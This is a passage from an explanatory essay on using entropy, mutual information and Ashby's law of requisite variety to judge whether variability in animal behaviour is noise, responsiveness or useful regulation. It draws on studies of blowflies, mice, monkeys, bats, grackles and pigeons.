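Each of the first four presses is new, so each is its own chunk. After that, the machine only repeats itself, so the rest of the session is one long chunk. The total is five chunks, whether the session has 100 presses or a million. The 16-press routine makes ten chunks, and its total also stops growing. A random sequence keeps producing new patterns, so it makes about 30 chunks in 100 presses and about 1,500 in 10,000.

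The number of chunks is closely related to the entropy rate. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues explain a theorem by Ziv, which states that multiplying the number of chunks by the logarithm of the sequence length, with the number of possible responses as the base, and dividing by the length gives a value that approaches the normalised entropy rate as the sequence grows. They find this surprising because entropy depends on probabilities, but a count of distinct patterns takes no account of how often each one occurs.

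The normalised score can still be inaccurate for short sequences. The cycler's score should be zero, but it is about 0.17 after 100 presses and falls to 0.003 after 10,000. In tests on three simulated two-symbol sources, the same researchers found that their estimates followed the right trend with 256 symbols and almost matched the true values with more than 1,000. But they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the agreement concerns the shape of the curves more than their level. For an animal's session, the safest comparison is with random and shuffled sequences of the same length.

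The table shows the results of these checks for the four patterns that Kong and colleagues simulated. The U-values for single responses are theirs. The other figures follow from the patterns, and those for the random pattern are typical values.

| Pattern of 100 responses | U-value, single responses | U-value, pairs | Entropy given the previous response (bits) | Lempel-Ziv chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
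| One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeat | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Cycle | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 5 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 30 |

### Randomness and structure

Entropy rate and Lempel-Ziv complexity can detect fixed sequences, but noise still scores highest on both. The matcher has the same entropy rate as the random responder only because its signals arrive at random. If the signals came in a fixed order, the matcher would press the buttons in that order and its entropy rate would be zero. An animal that tracks a predictable world perfectly would therefore score lower on these measures than one that presses levers at random.

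Some physicists wanted a measure that gives a low score to both noise and rigid order. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* (2010) begins with two systems that physicists regard as simple. A perfect crystal has almost no entropy because its atoms follow strict rules of symmetry, while an isolated ideal gas has the maximum because all its accessible states are equally likely.

The proposed measure multiplies the entropy by the "disequilibrium", the distance between the actual distribution and a perfectly even one. The crystal and the gas both score zero, because the crystal has zero entropy and the gas has zero disequilibrium. Systems in between score more than zero.

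This measure works for crystals and gases but is of little use for the machines, because all six score zero. The constant responder has no entropy, and the other five spread their presses evenly, so they have no disequilibrium. A rat that pressed one lever more often than the others would score higher than the matcher. Like the U-value, the measure depends only on the response distribution, so it cannot detect structure in the order of responses or in their relation to the signals.

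Excess entropy takes order into account. To calculate it, the observer subtracts the entropy rate from the rise in entropy at each block length, then adds up the differences. The total is the amount of information that past responses give about future ones. It is zero for the random responder, because its past responses don't help predict its future ones, and also for the constant responder, because its future responses are already certain.

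For the cycler, though, the excess entropy is 2 bits, and for the 16-press routine it is 4. In general, it equals the logarithm of the cycle's length. *Synchronizing to Periodicity* interprets this as phase information, which is what one needs to know where in the cycle the system is. The same paper compares three different sequences that each repeat every eight steps. All three have an entropy rate of zero and an excess entropy of 3 bits, although their entropies grow differently as the blocks lengthen. Some measures of structure are zero for every perfectly ordered sequence, while among these sequences excess entropy is zero only for those that never change.

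Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, reviews several more measures of this type:

- Statistical complexity is the least information about the past that an observer must keep in order to predict the future as well as possible. The cycler needs 2 bits, to record which of four positions it is in, and the random responder needs none.
- Effective complexity is the length of the shortest description of a sequence's regularities, leaving out its random details.
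- Logical depth is the computing time needed to produce a sequence from its shortest description. A random sequence is shallow, because its shortest description is just the sequence written out.

Effective complexity and logical depth cannot, in general, be computed exactly, so researchers use compression programs to approximate them. Dehghani also argues that the same sequence can contain a good deal of both regularity and randomness, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Single numbers such as the entropy rate measure the amount of randomness in a sequence but provide little information about its regularity.

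An observer who has only the button presses cannot use any of these measures to distinguish the matcher from the random responder, because the two lists of presses are statistically identical. The matcher's presses depend on the signals, so the observer has to record the signals as well.

### Dividing the entropy into two parts

Once the observer has the signals, the previous section's formula for mutual information, H(R) minus H(R|S), divides the response entropy into two parts. The proof is short. The joint entropy H(S,R) is the uncertainty about a signal and its response taken together. An observer could resolve it by learning the signal first and then the response:

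H(S,R) = H(S) + H(R|S)

If signals and responses had nothing to do with each other, the joint entropy would equal the sum of the separate entropies. Mutual information is the amount by which it falls short of that sum, a definition that Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, also use:

I(S;R) = H(S) + H(R) − H(S,R)

Putting the first equation into the second cancels H(S) and leaves I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S), or:

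H(R) = I(S;R) + H(R|S)

H(R|S) is the average of the response entropies for each signal, weighted by how often the signal occurs. The noisy matcher gives the correct response to any signal with a probability of 0.8 and each of the three wrong ones with a probability of about 0.067. The correct response contributes 0.26 bits to the entropy and the errors contribute 0.78, for a total of 1.04. Subtracting this from the 2 bits of H(R) leaves 0.96 bits of mutual information.

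The noisy matcher is right 80% of the time but has less than half the mutual information of the perfect one. Unpredictable errors reduce mutual information quickly because each press could then have followed any of the four signals. A machine can also respond to the signals while always being wrong. One that picked at random among the three wrong buttons would have 0.42 bits of mutual information, because each press would rule out one of the four signals.

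Response entropy, H(R), is useful as an upper limit on mutual information, because H(R|S) in the equation cannot be negative. If an animal's response entropy is half a bit, its responses can carry at most half a bit of information about its situation, however well it perceives that situation. High response entropy makes responsiveness possible but is not evidence of it.

Low entropy is not evidence against responsiveness either. A monkey might give an alarm call whenever a predator appears, which happens on 1% of occasions, and otherwise stay silent. Its response entropy would be only 0.08 bits, but the predator's presence or absence would account for all of it. A monkey that called at random half the time would have 1 bit of entropy and no responsiveness. It therefore helps to report mutual information both in bits and as a share of response entropy. The share is 100% for the first monkey,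 zero for the second and 48% for the noisy matcher.

These calculations also depend on the order of the signals. If the signals ran 1, 2, 3, 4 in a fixed cycle and the cycler happened to start in step, its mutual information with them would be 2 bits, even though it ignores them. Transfer entropy guards against this mistake. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues define it as the information that the past of one series adds about the next item in a second series, beyond what the second series' own past gives. The cycler's own past makes its next press certain, so the signals add no information and the transfer entropy is zero.

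But a true matcher would also score zero with these signals, because it too would press the buttons in a fixed cycle. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change the order of the signals and see whether the presses change with it. This is why the example uses independent signals and experimenters randomise theirs.

### Total entropy and noise entropy in a fly's neuron

Neuroscientists use the same division to find out how much of a nerve cell's activity is a response to the outside world. Lewen, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, in *Neural coding of naturalistic motion stimuli*, recorded from H1, a blowfly nerve cell that responds to horizontal movement across a wide field of view. In a wooded area, they fixed the fly to a motor and rotated it the way flies turn when chasing one another, but at half the speed.

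The fly went through the same five seconds of motion 200 times. The researchers divided the recording into 30-millisecond windows and treated the pattern of electrical spikes in each as one response. They calculated the total entropy from all the patterns in the experiment, and Lewen and colleagues compare it to the size of the cell's vocabulary. They calculated the noise entropy by comparing the patterns at the same moment in different repetitions, when the fly was seeing the same thing. These correspond to H(R) and H(R|S), so their difference is the mutual information.

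The researchers ran the experiment at noon, half an hour before sunset and half an hour after. The spikes became more precise in brighter light. The timing of one spike varied by about 5.8 milliseconds after sunset, 1.4 before sunset and 0.95 at noon. The information also rose with the light, and in the two brighter conditions it made up about half of the total entropy when they timed the spikes to the nearest millisecond.

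A cell could convey more information by giving the same range of responses more reliably, which would lower the noise entropy, or by giving a wider range of responses with the same reliability, which would raise the total entropy. H1 mostly widened its range of responses, and its noise entropy hardly changed with the light.

In this case, greater response entropy did reflect greater responsiveness, but the researchers could only know this because they had repeated the stimulus. If they had measured only total entropy, they could not have distinguished this increase from one caused by noisier spikes.

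The share of entropy that carries information can also be misleading without the amount of information. When the researchers took a fly indoors and showed it a moving pattern on a screen, the cell conveyed much less information than it had outdoors. With a high-contrast pattern, however, the cell's responses were less varied than outdoors, and a slightly larger share of their entropy carried information.

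### Staying and switching

In a choice experiment, the relevant situation is often the outcome of the animal's last choice. In *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, Trepka, Spitmaan and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 277,000 choices by 16 mice and four monkeys. The mice licked one of two tubes for water, and the monkeys looked at one of two shapes for juice. Both tasks were forms of reversal learning in which the better option was rewarded more often, but not every time.

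The researchers classified each choice as staying with the previous option or switching to the other. They then calculated the entropy of staying and switching given three kinds of information:

- whether the last choice had brought a reward, which they call the entropy of reward-dependent strategy, or ERDS;
- whether the last choice had been the better or the worse option (EODS);
- both of these together (ERODS).

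Suppose an animal wins half the time, stays after 90% of its wins and switches after 90% of its losses. Overall it stays on half of the trials, so the entropy of its stay-or-switch choices is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing whether the animal has just won or lost reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the outcome accounts for the other 0.53 bits.

A low ERDS does not mean that the animal is responding to reward, however. An animal that stays on 90% of trials whether it wins or loses also has an ERDS of 0.47 bits. Its total entropy is 0.47 bits too, so the outcome accounts for none of it. Woo, Aguirre and colleagues note in *Mechanisms of adjustments to different types of uncertainty in the reward environment* that ERDS can rise because total entropy increases, mutual information decreases or both. Researchers therefore need to report at least two of the three quantities.

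The mismatcher has a counterpart in an animal that switches after 90% of its wins and stays after 90% of its losses. This animal has the same ERDS and the same mutual information as the sensible animal in the example. Trepka and colleagues note that a strong tendency either to stay or to switch after winning gives low entropy. These measures capture how consistently an animal responds, whether or not it responds correctly.

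Trepka and colleagues used their measures to explain why animals deviate from the matching law. This law predicts that an animal that gets 70% of its rewards from one option will choose that option 70% of the time. Animals usually choose the better option less often than this, which researchers call undermatching. The amount of undermatching varied widely between blocks of trials in both species.

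The part of ERODS that covers losses on the worse option was the best single predictor of matching, explaining about 50% of the variance for mice and 41% for monkeys. Older measures, such as how often an animal won or stayed, explained at most about 25%. The researchers concluded that animals undermatch when they respond inconsistently to losing on the worse option.

Some of this correlation probably arises because the measure multiplies the inconsistency of the animal's responses to these losses by how often the losses occur. An animal that chooses the worse option more often will lose on it more often, which raises the score even if its responses to losing are no less consistent. It will also tend to undermatch, since undermatching means choosing the worse option too much. Separating frequency from consistency would show how much of the 50% and 41% comes from each.

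A larger set of measures explained 74% of the variance for mice, compared with 48% for a model without the entropy measures. For monkeys, the figures were 57% and 49%. This is better evidence that the entropy measures help explain the variance, because the comparison model already included the animals' win rates and their tendency to repeat each option.

The researchers also used the measures to check computer models of learning. A standard model that updates the value of each option after every reward fitted the choices reasonably well, but animals simulated with it responded to losses on the worse option less consistently than real ones. Adding a memory for recent choices improved the model for monkeys, and adding memories for both choices and losses improved it for mice. Some of the variation that looked random under the standard model therefore depended on what the animal had recently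 done and experienced.

### When apparent noise is something the observer missed

That result illustrates the main limitation of the approach. H(R|S) is the variation in responses that the recorded situation does not explain. Some of it may depend on a situation or a memory that the observer did not record, so it cannot all be assumed to be noise.

The cycler, for example, has the same entropy given the signal as the random responder, 2 bits. But none of its variation is noise, because each press depends entirely on the machine's previous one.

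A delayed matcher would always give the correct response to the previous signal instead of the current one. Because the signals are independent, its presses would be unrelated to the current signal. Its response entropy would be 2 bits, both overall and given its previous response, its mutual information with the current signal would be zero, and its success rate would be 25%. Its row in the table at the start of this section would therefore be identical to the random responder's. But if the observer compared each press with the previous signal, the mutual information would be 2 bits.

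Checking earlier signals one at a time might miss a response that depends on a combination of signals. Suppose a machine adds the numbers of the current and previous signals and presses the corresponding button, going back to 1 after 4. Neither signal alone gives any information about the press, but the two together determine it completely. Dehghani calls the general case synergy, in which information appears only when an observer considers several sources at once.

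Simulated agents have been useful here because researchers can inspect their memories. Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agents had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle. Only three of the eight possible sensor readings were enough to identify a block. The other five could come from a small block, a large one or none at all, so an agent that reacted only to its current reading would often have had to guess.

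The researchers measured how much information the agents' internal states carried about the world beyond what was in the current sensor readings. This amount increased as the agents evolved and was correlated with how well they did the task. Such an agent could respond differently to the same sensor reading depending on where the block had been a few steps earlier. An observer who recorded only the sensor readings might attribute the difference to noise.

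The choice of response categories can also hide structure. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Woo, Balaji and Soltani, 2025) describes simulated agents that chose between coloured shapes. In some blocks of trials, only colour affected the chance of a reward. When the researchers scored each choice by whether the agent had stayed with the same shape, the entropy given the last outcome was close to its maximum of 1 bit. Scoring the same choices by colour gave a lower entropy, which changed as the agents learned. An observer who scored only shape would have concluded that the agents chose almost at random.

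Researchers can make the same comparison in real animals. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* used ERDS to examine whether monkeys associated rewards with a stimulus's identity or with their own action.

Variation in an animal's choices may even reflect its expectation of a change that has not happened. In the experiments that Woo, Aguirre and colleagues analysed, the better and worse options swapped places after each block of trials, and the length of a block was unpredictable. The researchers expected animals to choose more randomly when a block ran longer than usual, because the animals would be anticipating a swap. In mice, anticipating a swap went with more random choice, slower learning and faster forgetting, whereas in monkeys it went only with slower learning. An observer who ignored block length would have mistaken the mice's extra variation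 for carelessness.

Recording another variable can reduce the true conditional entropy but never increase it, so H(R|S) is an upper limit on the amount of noise. An observer can lower this limit by recording more about the situation, the animal's earlier responses and their outcomes. With limited data, however, every extra variable makes behaviour look more predictable than it is, as the previous section explained. An observer who tries enough variables will find one that seems to explain the noise. It is best to choose a few plausible variables in advance, compare each with a shuffled version of itself, and confirm any finding on new data.

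Even then, the observer cannot prove that what remains is noise. Dehghani distinguishes sequences that merely look random from those that no shorter description could reproduce, and there is no general method for telling the two apart. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a fixed procedure that starts from a seed. The random sequences in Kong and colleagues' simulations presumably came from such a procedure, in which case anyone with the program and the seed could have predicted all 100 responses.

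## Testing whether the variation is useful

An animal's responses can depend on its situation without benefiting it. An animal that reliably presses the wrong button shows as much mutual information between situation and response as one that reliably presses the right button. To test whether variation is useful, an observer therefore also has to record what each response achieves.

### The law of requisite variety

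In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how much variation a system needs for regulation. Regulation means keeping something important, such as body temperature, within safe limits despite outside disturbances. A tortoise's shell does this passively, while a fencer without armour does it actively by watching for each thrust and parrying it.

Ashby presents active regulation as a game between two players, a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, and the regulator sees the row and then picks a column. The outcome is the entry where the row and column meet. In his first table, the regulator wins if the outcome is *a*.

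| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, but it needs all three responses. If it always played α, the outcome would vary as much as the disturbance.

The law has two conditions. The regulator must know the disturbance before it responds, and no outcome may appear twice in the same column. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator then has to move to a new column for each new disturbance. With three responses it runs out of columns after three disturbances, and the fourth brings a new outcome. Nine disturbances and three responses therefore leave at least 9/3, or three, different outcomes. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

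V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(response)

V stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Ashby's summary was that "variety can destroy variety".

The law gives only a minimum, and the regulator may not be able to reach it. In Ashby's example table of nine disturbances and three responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below five, partly because the outcomes in two of the rows appear nowhere else.

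### From variety to entropy

Ashby also proved a version of the law for entropies. The disturbance is the situation, S, to which the regulator responds with R, and O is the outcome. The condition about columns becomes H(O|R) ≥ H(S|R), so for a given response the outcome is at least as uncertain as the situation. The proof starts from two ways of writing the joint entropy of situation and response:

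H(R) + H(S|R) = H(S) + H(R|S)

Replacing H(S|R) with H(O|R), which is at least as large, gives:

H(R) + H(O|R) ≥ H(S) + H(R|S)

The left side is now the joint entropy of response and outcome, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(O). Therefore:

H(O) ≥ H(S) − [H(R) − H(R|S)]

The part in square brackets is the mutual information between situation and response, as *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out. The law can therefore be written as:

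H(O) ≥ H(S) − I(S;R)

Only the part of the response entropy that is tied to the disturbance can cancel it. The rest, H(R|S), cancels nothing. Rearranging the formula, and using the fact that mutual information cannot exceed response entropy, gives:

H(S) − H(O) ≤ I(S;R) ≤ H(R)

The left side is the amount of regulation achieved, in bits. Regulation cannot exceed mutual information, which cannot exceed response entropy, so an animal's regulation can be far below both.

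The button-pressing machines show that responses can carry full information about the signals without cancelling all of their entropy. Suppose the outcome is the number of places the pressed button is above the correct one, counting from 4 back round to 1. The random responder has 2 bits of response entropy, but its outcomes are as unpredictable as the signals, so it cancels nothing. The matcher cancels all 2 bits. A machine that swaps buttons 2 and 3 but is otherwise right also has 2 bits of mutual information, because each signal always produces the same press and no two signals share one. But it is correct only half the time, and its outcomes have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so it cancels only half a bit.

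An outcome can be constant and still be wrong every time, as it is for the mismatcher. Ashby therefore also specifies a set of acceptable outcomes, such as those that an organism can survive. An observer has to do the same before deciding whether an animal's variation is useful.

One of Ashby's exercises illustrates that high capacity does not guarantee useful responses. He asks whether an insect with an optic nerve of 100 fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, could defend itself against ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits a second and the dangers amount to at most 10, so its capacity is ample, but the insect could still fly into a spider's web.

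### Where the law does not apply

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls requisite variety "a limited tautology" and argues that it is not a generally applicable law. Ashby had already accepted something close to the charge of tautology, writing that the law "owes nothing to experiment" and describes which arrangements a table can contain. The word "limited" is the more useful part of the criticism, because real situations often break the law's conditions.

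*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium whose only two actions are to increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. Many starting points and paths can end at the same food, so many disturbances lead to the same outcome, which the condition about columns rules out. Ashby's extended version of the law allows for this by subtracting the variety that the environment absorbs without the regulator's help.

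The bacterium also shows that random behaviour can be useful. Ashby calls the general method "hunt and stick". A golfer who has lost a ball can wander about until he finds it and then stop. A brain-damaged rat that remembers nothing of a maze can survive the same way, by wandering until it finds food and then stopping to eat. A rat that wandered just as randomly but did not stop at the food would starve. The two rats have the same entropy while they search, but the first survives because it stops when it finds food, which is its only response to its situation.

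To be useful, variation also has to suit the task. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) argues for a version of Ashby's law that accounts for scale, because information applies at particular scales. A rat that presses one lever with a hundred different degrees of force varies its behaviour a lot, but this variation wouldn't help it choose between levers.

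### Splitting a reversal test by phase

The same reasoning applies to analysing a reversal test. Suppose food is at A for 50 trials and then at B for 50. The table shows four animals, with entropies in bits.

| Animal | Entropy, whole session | Entropy within each phase | Information about the phase | Choices that find food | The same after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from A to B with the food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
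| Makes the right choice 80% of the time | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 80% | 50% |
| Chooses at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always chooses A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The perfect switcher and the random chooser have the same entropy over the whole session, but within each phase the switcher scores 0 and the random chooser scores 1. The animal that never switches also scores 0 within each phase, so the observer needs both the whole-session entropy and the within-phase entropy. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mutual information between the choice and the phase.

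The last column directly tests whether the variation is useful. The observer randomly reassigns the animal's choices to the 100 trials and counts how many would have found food. If the success rate falls, the timing of the choices was helping the animal find food. For an animal that always chose the empty place, the rate would rise from zero to 50%.

A real animal cannot match the one in the first row, because it learns that the food has moved only by finding nothing at A. Ashby calls this kind of regulator error-controlled. His example is a thermostat, which responds to a cold flask put in the water only after the temperature drops. Such a regulator can never be perfect, because it gets its information from the errors it is meant to prevent. An animal that makes a single mistake after the reversal has an entropy of 0.14 bits in the second phase, not zero.

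### Bats and grackles

*Serial reversal learning in nectar-feeding bats* (Chidambaram, Wintergerst and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this kind on wild bats in flight cages in Costa Rica. Each of the 14 bats that completed the experiment had its own two artificial flowers, only one of which gave nectar at any time. The nectar switched to the other flower after every 50 visits, up to five times a night.

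The table shows the average share of visits to the rewarding flower during the first two blocks. The entropies are calculated from these averages, so the entropy of a single bat would typically be somewhat lower.

| Visits | Share to the rewarding flower | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 54.5% | 0.99 |
| 11–20 | 92.1% | 0.40 |
| 41–50 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 51–60, just after the first reversal | 13.6% | 0.57 |
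| 91–100 | 96.4% | 0.22 |

In the first block, entropy fell as the bats learned. Just after the reversal, entropy was lower than at the start of the night, but the bats did far worse than chance because most of them kept returning to the empty flower. A fall in entropy is therefore a sign of learning only if success rises with it.

The best simple strategy for this task is "win-stay, lose-shift": staying with a flower that has just given nectar and leaving one that has not. A bat using it makes one empty visit per reversal. The bats never quite achieved this, but they switched faster with each reversal on the first night and then stopped improving. Their training had forced them to alternate between the two flowers, which may have made them more willing to switch from the start, but would not explain why they got faster.

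The bats also made about 10% of their visits to six other flowers that had given them no food since the first night of training. These visits lowered their success rate and raised the entropy of their choices over all eight flowers. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that an animal adapted to a changing environment should not commit completely to the best option, since it could not discover a better one that way.

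In *Bayesian reinforcement learning models reveal how great-tailed grackles improve their behavioral flexibility*, Lukas, McCune and colleagues (2024) tried to separate learning from randomness. They reanalysed data from 19 wild-caught grackles that had looked for food in a light grey or a dark grey tube. Once a bird had chosen correctly on 17 of its last 20 trials, the experimenters moved the food to the other tube, which counted as a reversal. Eleven birds had one reversal. The other eight continued until they had completed two in a row within 50 trials each, which took six to eight reversals.

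The researchers fitted a model with two parameters to each bird's choices. The first is the updating rate, φ, which determines how far a new result changes what the bird expects from a tube:

new expectation = (1 − φ) × old expectation + φ × result

The result is 1 if the bird finds food and 0 if it does not. The second parameter is sensitivity, λ, which determines how strongly the bird prefers the tube from which it expects more:

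probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ × (expectation for A − expectation for B)))

With a sensitivity of zero, the bird chooses at random, regardless of what it has learned. When the sensitivity is high, it almost always chooses the tube it expects to be better.

Over the series of reversals, the eight birds went from needing 75 trials per reversal to 40. Their average updating rate rose from 0.03 to 0.07, and their sensitivity fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The fall in sensitivity made their choices more random for the same expectations. For the start of a reversal, Lukas and colleagues used expectations of 0.7 for one tube and 0.1 for the other. With those values, the entropy of a bird's next choice is 0.38 bits at the old sensitivity and 0.55 bits at the new one.

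The birds that had become more flexible were therefore also somewhat more random, as one would expect if entropy measured flexibility, but the extra randomness does not seem to have made them faster. Among all 19 birds, the updating rate predicted how quickly they completed their first reversal, with about ten fewer trials for each increase of 0.01, but sensitivity did not. Among the eight trained birds, improvement also correlated with the rise in updating rate and not with the change in sensitivity, although eight birds are too few for this to be conclusive.

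The grackle results fit poorly with the model by Lea and colleagues, in which flexibility is a parameter that turns response strengths into response probabilities. Sensitivity has that role in the grackle model, but in this task the updating rate, which affects what the bird knows, better predicted what most researchers would call flexibility.

### When low entropy is the better behaviour

Ashby gives the example of a driver on a winding lane, who turns the steering wheel a great deal to keep the car at an almost constant distance from the verge. He uses it to show that the same behaviour can look varied or constant, depending on what the observer measures. On a straight road, the same steering would take the car off the road.

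The right amount of entropy therefore depends on the task. Unless the task rewards unpredictability itself, an animal's entropy over a whole session should approach the entropy of the correct responses. If the food is at A for 90 trials and at B for 10, an animal that always chooses correctly scores 0.47 bits, while one that chooses at random scores 1 bit. If the food never moves, an animal that always chooses correctly scores zero.

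Low entropy can be better even when no option is certain to win. Suppose one option wins 70% of the time and the other 30%. Always choosing the first wins 70% of the time and has an entropy of zero. Choosing it on 70% of trials has an entropy of 0.88 bits and wins only 58% of the time. Choosing at random has an entropy of 1 bit and wins 50% of the time. As long as the odds stay the same and the chooser knows them, any variation lowers the expected win rate.

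As an animal learns a task, the entropy of its responses within each situation should fall, but their overall entropy need not. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which *A Bayesian brain model of adaptive behavior* describes in detail, is a good example. A participant matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and has to work out the current rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect". After a run of successes, the examiner changes the rule without warning.

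The participant's choices remain spread over the four cards throughout, because different cards need different matches. Someone who has found the new rule can therefore have the same entropy over cards as someone who is stuck on the old one. The participant's uncertainty about the rule should fall as they learn it, from 1.58 bits when all three rules seem equally likely to zero when only one seems possible. After a change of rule, it should rise while the participant tries the alternatives, then fall again. For this reason, the paper calculates entropy over the rules that a simulated participant considers possible, not over its responses.

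### Entropy as an index of exploration

Trying alternatives is a form of exploration, which means choosing an option to learn about it instead of choosing the one that seems best. Exploration normally makes choices more varied, and some researchers measure it with entropy.

In *Neural and sympathetic activity associated with exploration in decision-making* (2014), Ohira, Ichikawa and colleagues asked 16 young men to choose repeatedly between two abstract drawings. Each choice won or lost them 100 yen. In one condition, one drawing won 70% of the time and the other 30%. In the other, both won half the time, so there was nothing to learn. The researchers used much the same measure as Trepka and colleagues, the entropy of staying or switching given the last outcome. They also measured brain activity, cardiovascular activity and stress hormones.

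When there was something to learn, men with higher entropy had larger increases in norepinephrine, a hormone linked to bodily arousal. When the outcomes were random, entropy did not show this relation to arousal, but it correlated with activity in prefrontal and parietal brain regions. The same entropy score may therefore reflect different processes, depending on whether exploring could have helped.

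An earlier experiment by the same group also found a link between arousal and entropy, but only after a reversal. This is some evidence that the index measures more than carelessness. But the hormone in that experiment was epinephrine, so the second result is not an exact replication. The group also tested seven bodily measures in two conditions on only 16 people, so a link could easily arise by chance. And arousal might make people choose more erratically, which would raise entropy without any exploration.

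As Ohira and colleagues note, always staying with the same drawing gives the minimum score, and so does win-stay, lose-shift. In the 70% condition, however, always staying with the better drawing wins 70% of the time in the long run and win-stay, lose-shift wins only 58%. (The lowest possible score is also not quite zero. The researchers added 1 to every count to stabilise the estimates, so a perfectly consistent participant would score a little under 0.3 in a block of 40 trials.)

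Entropy can also miss exploration. An animal that repeatedly inspects four feeding sites in a fixed order is exploring, but its next choice is completely predictable from its last. An observer can distinguish exploration from noise by checking whether the animal samples more when there is something to find out, such as after a reversal, and whether it then uses what it finds. The bats' visits to the other six flowers may have been exploration even though they pass neither check, because those flowers never provided a reward again.

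### Entropy as an index of welfare

Zoo researchers value varied behaviour for a different reason. Animals suffer when they cannot do things they are strongly motivated to do, such as forage or hide. Miller and colleagues argue that the more natural behaviours an animal performs, the less likely it is that its enclosure is preventing an important one. This argument does not require each behaviour to be the correct response to a situation, so it suits entropy better than arguments about flexibility do.

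The evidence is fairly consistent. Their review found 28 studies of enrichment, which means giving animals more stimulating surroundings or activities. Behaviour was more diverse with enrichment in 22 of them and not significantly different in the other six. Animals with parasites or poor health tended to have less diverse behaviour, and shelter dogs' behaviour was less diverse on arrival than four weeks later. Chimpanzees and dolphins with more diverse behaviour had lower levels of stress-hormone products. Three studies found less diverse behaviour in animals that performed more abnormal repetitive behaviour, but a study of two bear species found no such relationship.

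Part of the enrichment result is probably automatic, because using a new object makes an animal's behaviour more diverse whether or not the animal feels better. The studies also measured diversity in different ways. Some only counted behaviours or compared the time spent on each, so the total of 22 is not specifically evidence for entropy. Miller and colleagues say that researchers have not yet validated behavioural diversity as an indicator of good welfare, and recommend using it alongside other measures.

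They demonstrate this with a single Amur leopard, whose keepers replaced its feeding schedule with sequences of cues, such as scents and sounds, that could last several days before food appeared. The leopard's behaviour became more diverse and it paced less. The fall in pacing makes the rise in diversity easier to interpret, because a low diversity score has at least two possible causes. Miller and colleagues note that when a few behaviours dominate, the animal may lack flexibility, or its surroundings may give it too little to do.

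## When animals and people are rewarded for varying

Reward usually makes behaviour less varied. Johansen, Killeen and Sagvolden (2007), in *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, put rats in a chamber with 20 holes in one wall. The rats earned water by poking their noses into one particular hole. The highest possible entropy for 20 holes is 4.32 bits. Control rats started at about 3 bits, and the curve fitted to their data falls to about 1.3 bits by the 120th reward. Rats from a strain used as a model of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder started at about 3.7 bits and fell to about 2. They learned more slowly than the controls, taking longer to give up the unrewarded holes and making only 40% of their pokes in the right one, against 55% for the controls.

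In other experiments, animals earn rewards by varying their responses, so these experiments provide the best case for treating high entropy as an achievement.

### Lag schedules

Most of these experiments use a lag schedule, which rewards a sequence of responses only if it differs from each of the last *n* sequences. Under lag 5, for example, a pigeon might peck eight times across two keys, which allows 256 sequences. It gets food if the sequence differs from all of its previous five. If it repeats one of them, it gets a timeout, a short period of darkness in which the keys do nothing.

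A pigeon can satisfy any lag schedule without being unpredictable. Under lag 5, it could learn six sequences and cycle through them in the same order. It could also peck at random, but would sometimes repeat a recent sequence by chance. The table compares the two strategies using long-run values calculated from the rules.

| Schedule | Sequences needed for a perfect rotation | U-value of the rotation | Success rate of random pecking |
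|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pecks, lag 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 88% |
| 4 pecks, lag 5 | 6 | 0.65 | 72% |
| 4 pecks, lag 10 | 11 | 0.86 | 52% |
| 8 pecks, lag 5 | 6 | 0.32 | 98% |
| 8 pecks, lag 50 | 51 | 0.71 | 82% |

Rotating through 51 sequences of eight pecks in a fixed order always earns more rewards than pecking at random. But the lag schedule makes random pecking the easier strategy, since a pigeon is unlikely to memorise all the sequences and their order.

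When Page and Neuringer published their pigeon experiments in 1985, there was evidence that reward could not produce variety. Nergaard and Holth recount that Schwartz had required pigeons to vary their sequences of pecks and found that they kept repeating their favourites. But Schwartz also required exactly four pecks on each key, and a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. Only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck sequences meet that rule, so a pigeon pecking at random would have failed nearly three trials in four.

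Page and Neuringer dropped the rule, and their pigeons earned significantly more food. But the pigeons' sequences were no more varied than those of pigeons tested with the rule, so the rule explains Schwartz's low success rates better than it explains the repetition. In most of their experiments, Page and Neuringer also made the pigeons pause between pecks, but they didn't discuss the effect of the pause, which later turned out to be large.

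They then tried different lags with sequences of eight pecks. The percentage of different sequences rose as they increased the lag from 5 to 25, and fell slightly between 25 and 50.

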